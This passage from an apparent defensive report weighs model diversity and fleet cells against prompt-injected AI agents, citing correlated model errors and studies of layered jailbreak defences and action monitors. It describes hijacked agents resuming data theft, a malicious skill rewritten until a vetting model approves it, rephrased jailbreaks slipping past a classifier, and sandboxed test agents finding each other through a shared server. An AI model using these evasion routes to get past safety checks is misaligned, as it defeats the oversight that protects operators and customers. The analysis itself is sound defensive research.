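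Restoring service can restart the attack. Suppose the model provider suspends the 300 agents on Monday and readmits them on Wednesday. Their memories still contain the instruction, so they may resume sending customer records that night. Operators have to remove the instruction from the agents' memories, and from any shared documents or records that hold copies, before reconnecting them. They should also keep a copy for investigators where no agent can read it.

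Cleaning hijacked agents remotely would be much harder than removing QakBot was. The FBI's program could uninstall a known piece of software, but a hijacked agent's memory mixes the attacker's text with the owner's notes, and the agent may have rewritten both. Anyone editing that memory remotely would have to read and change the owner's information, which the FBI said it avoided doing in the 2023 operation.

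Defenders could try sending the agents a message telling them to delete the hostile instruction. Conficker and Sality would have rejected software without the right signature, but a hijacked agent has already followed a stranger's text. The defenders' message would itself be a prompt injection, with unpredictable results. One agent might delete the instruction, another might ignore the message, and a third might erase notes its owner needed. A court approving such a message would have much less assurance about its effects than the court that approved QakBot's uninstaller.

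### Takedowns of agents by December 2026

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public record of a takedown of hijacked AI agents. OpenAI shut down its own test agents in July 2026, but no outside attacker had hijacked them, and OpenAI controlled the whole system. The accounts Anthropic banned in 2025 belonged to the attackers. Revoking Drift's tokens in August 2025 cut off a chat agent used by hundreds of companies, but the thieves had stolen its credentials and were not giving it orders.

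CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* describes a botnet that infected software developers' computers and stole their credentials until the company and its partners disrupted it in May 2026. Coding agents often run on such computers, but there is no evidence that Glassworm took control of any agents. The botnet's operators had built four control channels, one of which stored server addresses in transactions on the Solana blockchain, where nobody can delete them.

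## Diversity and separation as defences

Patches and takedowns limit the damage from a shared weakness after someone has found it. An operator can also limit the damage in advance by running its agents on different models and software (diversity), or by keeping identical agents apart so that an attack on one group doesn't reach the rest (separation). Security specialists have argued about diversity for more than twenty years, at first over Microsoft Windows.

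### The dispute over Windows

In *CyberInsecurity*, Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance endangered society. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002. They believed worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread fast because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws.

They also pointed out that spare machines with the same flaw don't protect against an attack that reaches them all, so the owner needs computers of different kinds. The trade association that published the report had already warned about software monopolies during the American antitrust case against Microsoft.

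Critics doubted that the number of copies was the main problem. ADTmag's *Questioning the Monoculture Argument* (2004) blamed shoddy programming and attackers' dislike of Microsoft, and said that no similar worms had hit Apache, a widely used web server. This overlooked the Slapper worm, which had spread among Apache servers in 2002 through a flaw in OpenSSL. The article's better argument was that a software company can repair its product during an outbreak, unlike a farmer whose potatoes have blight.

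IT World Canada reported the argument that a company with a single vendor can roll out patches more easily and spend less on training. Geer replied that some owners will never patch, and that companies on a different system are at least safe from attacks on the vulnerable one. eWeek's *Theres More than One Monoculture* warned that deliberately mixing systems adds complexity, which would probably lead to more human error.

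Schneier (2010), who co-wrote the 2003 report, had come to put less weight on diversity. In *Software Monoculture*, he still called monoculture dangerous but thought effort spent protecting existing systems mattered more.

The record of mass patching, from Code Red onwards, supports Geer's argument where each owner has to install the fix. His critics' argument is stronger for hosted models, because a provider can change the model for every agent at once, although CrowdStrike's faulty file showed how much damage a single update channel can do. Diversity is therefore most useful where there is no quick central fix, as with agent frameworks, downloaded models and prompt injection.

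### Better for each user and worse for all

A shared system can do harm even if nobody attacks it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled two firms that each hire one person from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own evaluator or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under fairly mild conditions, using the algorithm can be in each firm's interest even though the two firms hire worse people overall than if both had used their own evaluators.

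In an example with invented numbers, only one of three applicants is any good. A firm's own evaluator ranks that applicant first 50% of the time, second 30% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks the same applicant first 55% of the time, second 25% and last 20%. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring the good applicant.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses its own evaluator | Other firm uses the algorithm |
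|---|---|---|
| Its own evaluator | 41.3% | 39.6% |
| The algorithm | 44.4% | 40.0% |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 40.0% chance of hiring the good applicant, down from 41.3% when both used their own evaluators. If the algorithm ranks the good applicant last, both firms miss out, whereas separate evaluators may not both make that mistake.

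Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that, in a more general version of the model, the total value of the people hired when every firm chooses selfishly is at least half of what the best combination of choices would give. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper was by Jon Kleinberg.) The proof requires that, for any two applicants, a ranking is more likely to put them in the right order than the wrong one. Without some such condition, the loss from selfish choices has no limit.

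An attacker can deliberately break that condition. Suppose many operators use the same model to vet skills for their agents, and the model is usually right about which of two skills is safer. The attacker can keep rewriting a malicious skill until the model rates it above the legitimate ones. All of these operators then install it, and the limit no longer applies.

### Dividing a fleet among four model families

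Suppose an operator runs 10,000 agents on one family of models. Each year there is a 0.5% chance that attackers find a flaw that compromises every agent on that family. The operator could instead divide its agents equally among four families, each with an independent 0.5% chance.

| | One family | Four families |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses per year | 50 agents | 50 agents |
| Agents lost to one flaw | 10,000 | 2,500 |
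| Chance that some family fails in a year | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| Chance of losing at least half the fleet in a year | 0.5% | 0.015% |

The 2.0% is 1 − 0.995⁴. Bad years are four times as common, but in nearly all of them the operator keeps three quarters of its agents.

Whether this is an improvement depends on how harm grows with the number of agents lost. If it grows with the square of the number, perhaps because a large clean-up overwhelms the staff, four families cut the expected harm to about a quarter. If every incident does the same harm however many agents it involves, four families quadruple the expected harm. This second case applies when compromising one agent is enough for the attacker. For example, if every agent can open the same customer database, an attacker needs only one of the four families to fail, so the yearly chance of losing the database rises from 0.5% to 2.0%.

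The families may also differ in quality, as the models in Gray Swan's competitions did. If each of the three added families had a 2% chance of a fatal flaw each year, expected losses would rise from 50 agents to about 160.

The assumption of independence matters even more. With four independent families, the operator would lose the whole fleet about once in 1.6 billion years. If a tenth of each family's risk came from a cause that affects all four, the operator would lose the whole fleet about once in 2,000 years. That is still a tenth as often as with one family, but the shared cause would account for nearly all the remaining risk of total loss.

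### Programs and models that fail together

In 1986 Knight and Leveson reported a test of this assumption on ordinary software, using 27 versions of a program that different people had written independently to the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs more often than independence would predict. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier theory by Eckhardt and Lee, which explains such shared failures by the difficulty of the inputs.

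Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random tenth of the hard inputs and none of the easy ones. Each program then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on one input in a million. Instead, they fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000, because the programmers found the same inputs difficult, even without copying from each other.

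Later work was more encouraging. In one experiment, better training and stable specifications sharply reduced joint failures. In theory, programs developed by two very different methods could fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. Almeida and colleagues had 14 language models write programs for three tasks. Pairs of these programs could be more reliable than single ones, especially when they came from different sources, but the gain varied with the task and the programming language.

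Language models also share mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In a set of 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement may come from questions with one tempting wrong answer. But models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An operator that picks the best model from each company may therefore get less variety than it expects.

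Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to screen applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' interview decisions had been independent. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable, so shared error may not explain the whole difference.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Put into the formula for the effective number of agents in a fleet, this gives

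9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

Choosing judges from different model families didn't make their errors independent. The three most correlated pairs were Claude with Gemini, GPT-4o with Claude, and Mistral with DeepSeek. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

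These were ordinary mistakes, and nobody has measured the equivalent correlation for fatal security flaws. If it were also 0.391, a family with a 0.5% yearly risk would have a 39% chance of failing in any year when another given family failed. The transfer of attacks between models in Gray Swan's competitions also suggests that different families share weaknesses, as does the effect of training models from different companies on text from one teacher model.

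### Layers of defence

An attack that has to get past several checks in a row fails if any one of them catches it. Adding a check should therefore help even if the attacker needs only one foothold, provided the new check catches something the others miss. Diversity across the fleet works differently, because a fleet with four families gives an attacker four chances to find a foothold.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer harmful requests. With no defence, their main automated attack succeeded 74% of the time on Vicuna-7B, a small open model. They then stacked the six weakest defences, and 57% of requests got past the whole stack, compared with the 47% they would have predicted from the requests that got past each defence separately. The best of the six let through 65% by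 itself, so the other five added little.

The seventh defence was a separate language model trained to recognise harmful text. By itself, it let through 3% of attacks, and the full stack of seven let through 2%, too small a difference to be reliable. But another kind of attack, which rewrote each request in innocent-looking terms, got past this model 19% of the time with about a thirtieth of the search effort. The full stack also refused 83% of a set of harmless prompts, compared with 8% for the undefended model, and few companies would accept that many refusals.

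Alotaibi and Ahmed could not show that similarities between the defences caused the overlap. No two defences failed on the same requests noticeably more often than two runs of the attack succeeded on the same requests with no defence present. Most of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others, much as separately written programs fail together because some inputs are harder than others.

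Their tests used small, older models and did not cover prompt injection. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, came closer to testing agents by running five checks on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which the checks should have blocked. Four of the checks were language models, and the fifth was a list of 174 fixed rules that looked for patterns in the text of each action.

Two of the models each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions, and 5.2% got past both. If their errors were independent, 1.1% would have got past both. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those models, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

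To compare pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the same joint result. If P is the share that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates, the number is

n = ln(P)/ln(g).

The two models together were worth ln(0.052)/ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. On Yang's stricter count, which treats a referral to a human as a failure to stop the action, any two models together were worth between 1.2 and 1.4 layers, and the rules together with any one model were worth between 1.9 and 2.1. A further model from another developer did no better when paired with the original four than they did when paired with each other.

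An operator seems to gain more from adding a different kind of check than from adding another company's model, but the new check also has to work well. The rule list missed 53% of actions involving cloud services and other areas it wasn't written for. Yang then added rules for cloud services, which cut the list's overall misses by a fifth. The language models had already caught nearly everything the new rules caught, so the rules and models together did no better than before.

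Yang's test also had no attacker who adapted to the checks. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. On another research team's set of risky commands, the errors of the rule-and-model pairs were only about halfway between fully shared and fully independent.

### Dividing a fleet into cells

Separation limits what agents share while they run, without making the agents themselves different. It divides the fleet into groups of agents called cells, each with its own software server, credential store, memory, message channels and spending limit. There appears to be no published test of cells in a fleet of AI agents, so the case for them rests on past incidents and arithmetic.

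Suppose the operator divides its 10,000 agents into 20 cells of 500, each with its own credential store and a spending limit of $5,000 a day. A thief who steals the master key to one store reaches 500 agents instead of 10,000. Hijacked agents in one cell can waste at most $5,000 a day. If all the cells shared a daily limit of $100,000, those agents could waste all of it, and the other agents would have to stop work too.

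Dividing a fleet into cells only works if nothing connects the cells. OpenAI gave each of its test agents a separate sandbox, but about 1,200 of them found each other through the server that supplied their software. Twenty separate servers, with the agents spread evenly among them, would have created groups of about 60, which might have slowed the agents down. But 53 agents were enough to post more than a thousand messages in three hours. Every server would also have had the same flaws, so agents from each group could have reached the internet and met there.

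A worm can also spread between cells through only a few links. Suppose it infects all 500 agents in a cell. Five of them each exchange messages with one agent in another cell, and each of those contacts has a 20% chance of passing the worm on. An infected cell then infects one other cell on average, which is the threshold at which an outbreak can keep going. To stay below it, the operator would need fewer links or a strict check on the messages that cross them.

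An attacker can also repeat a successful attack on each cell in turn. If breaking into a cell takes an hour and the operator notices after three hours, the operator loses three cells, or 1,500 agents. The agents that exploited PaperCut's flaws broke into 78 organisations in an hour, so an operator facing a similar attack could lose all 20 cells before anyone responded. The benefit of cells depends on how quickly the operator can detect an attack and shut off the other cells.

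Separating agents into cells does not protect them from a hostile email that reaches every inbox and exploits a weakness in their shared model. Reid and colleagues call this kind of failure "monoculture collapse".

An experiment on opinions gives some indirect evidence that isolating agents stops them from influencing each other but does not remove the effect of a shared model. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, gave 25 agents running on the same small model a range of starting positions on a contested topic and measured the variance of their positions after ten rounds. Agents that could read each other's replies ended with less variance than isolated ones in 98 of 108 runs. But the isolated agents also lost 44% of their variance on average, because the shared model pulled them in similar directions.

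### Costs and remaining shared causes

The main drawback of diversity is the extra skilled work it requires. The operator has to test every job on every model family, keep up with each provider's changes and train staff on several systems. The same instructions may also work well on one model and badly on another, so customers could get uneven service.

The main expense of using cells is duplicated equipment and spare capacity. If each agent is busy a fifth of the time, independently of the others, a fleet of 10,000 has 2,000 busy agents on average and needs capacity for about 2,120 to stay three standard deviations above that. If the fleet is divided into 20 cells of 500, each cell needs capacity for about 127 busy agents, for a total of about 2,540, or 20% more. Cells can also save the operator work by providing ready-made groups for staged updates and for comparing agents' behaviour.

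| Shared cause | Effect of using several model families | Effect of dividing the fleet into cells |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in one model family | Only that family's agents are exposed | None if the attack can reach every cell |
| Bug in a common framework | None | The attacker has to break into each cell |
| Stolen master key | None if every family uses the same key | The thief reaches one cell |
| Agent worm | Slower spread if some models resist it | The worm stays in one cell if there are no links |
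| Malicious software update | None if every family uses the same software | Smaller loss if cells update at different times |
| Outage at one model provider | Agents on other providers' models keep working | None if every cell uses that provider |
| Models trained on the same teacher's text | None | None |

An operator can combine diversity and separation, but the benefit depends on how it assigns model families to cells. Suppose the 20 cells use four model families, and one hijacked agent is enough to take over its cell. If every cell contains agents from all four families, a fatal flaw in any family lets an attacker into all 20 cells. The yearly chance of losing the whole fleet is then about 2%, four times the chance with one family and no cells. If each cell uses a single family, the same flaw exposes five cells, or 2,500 agents.
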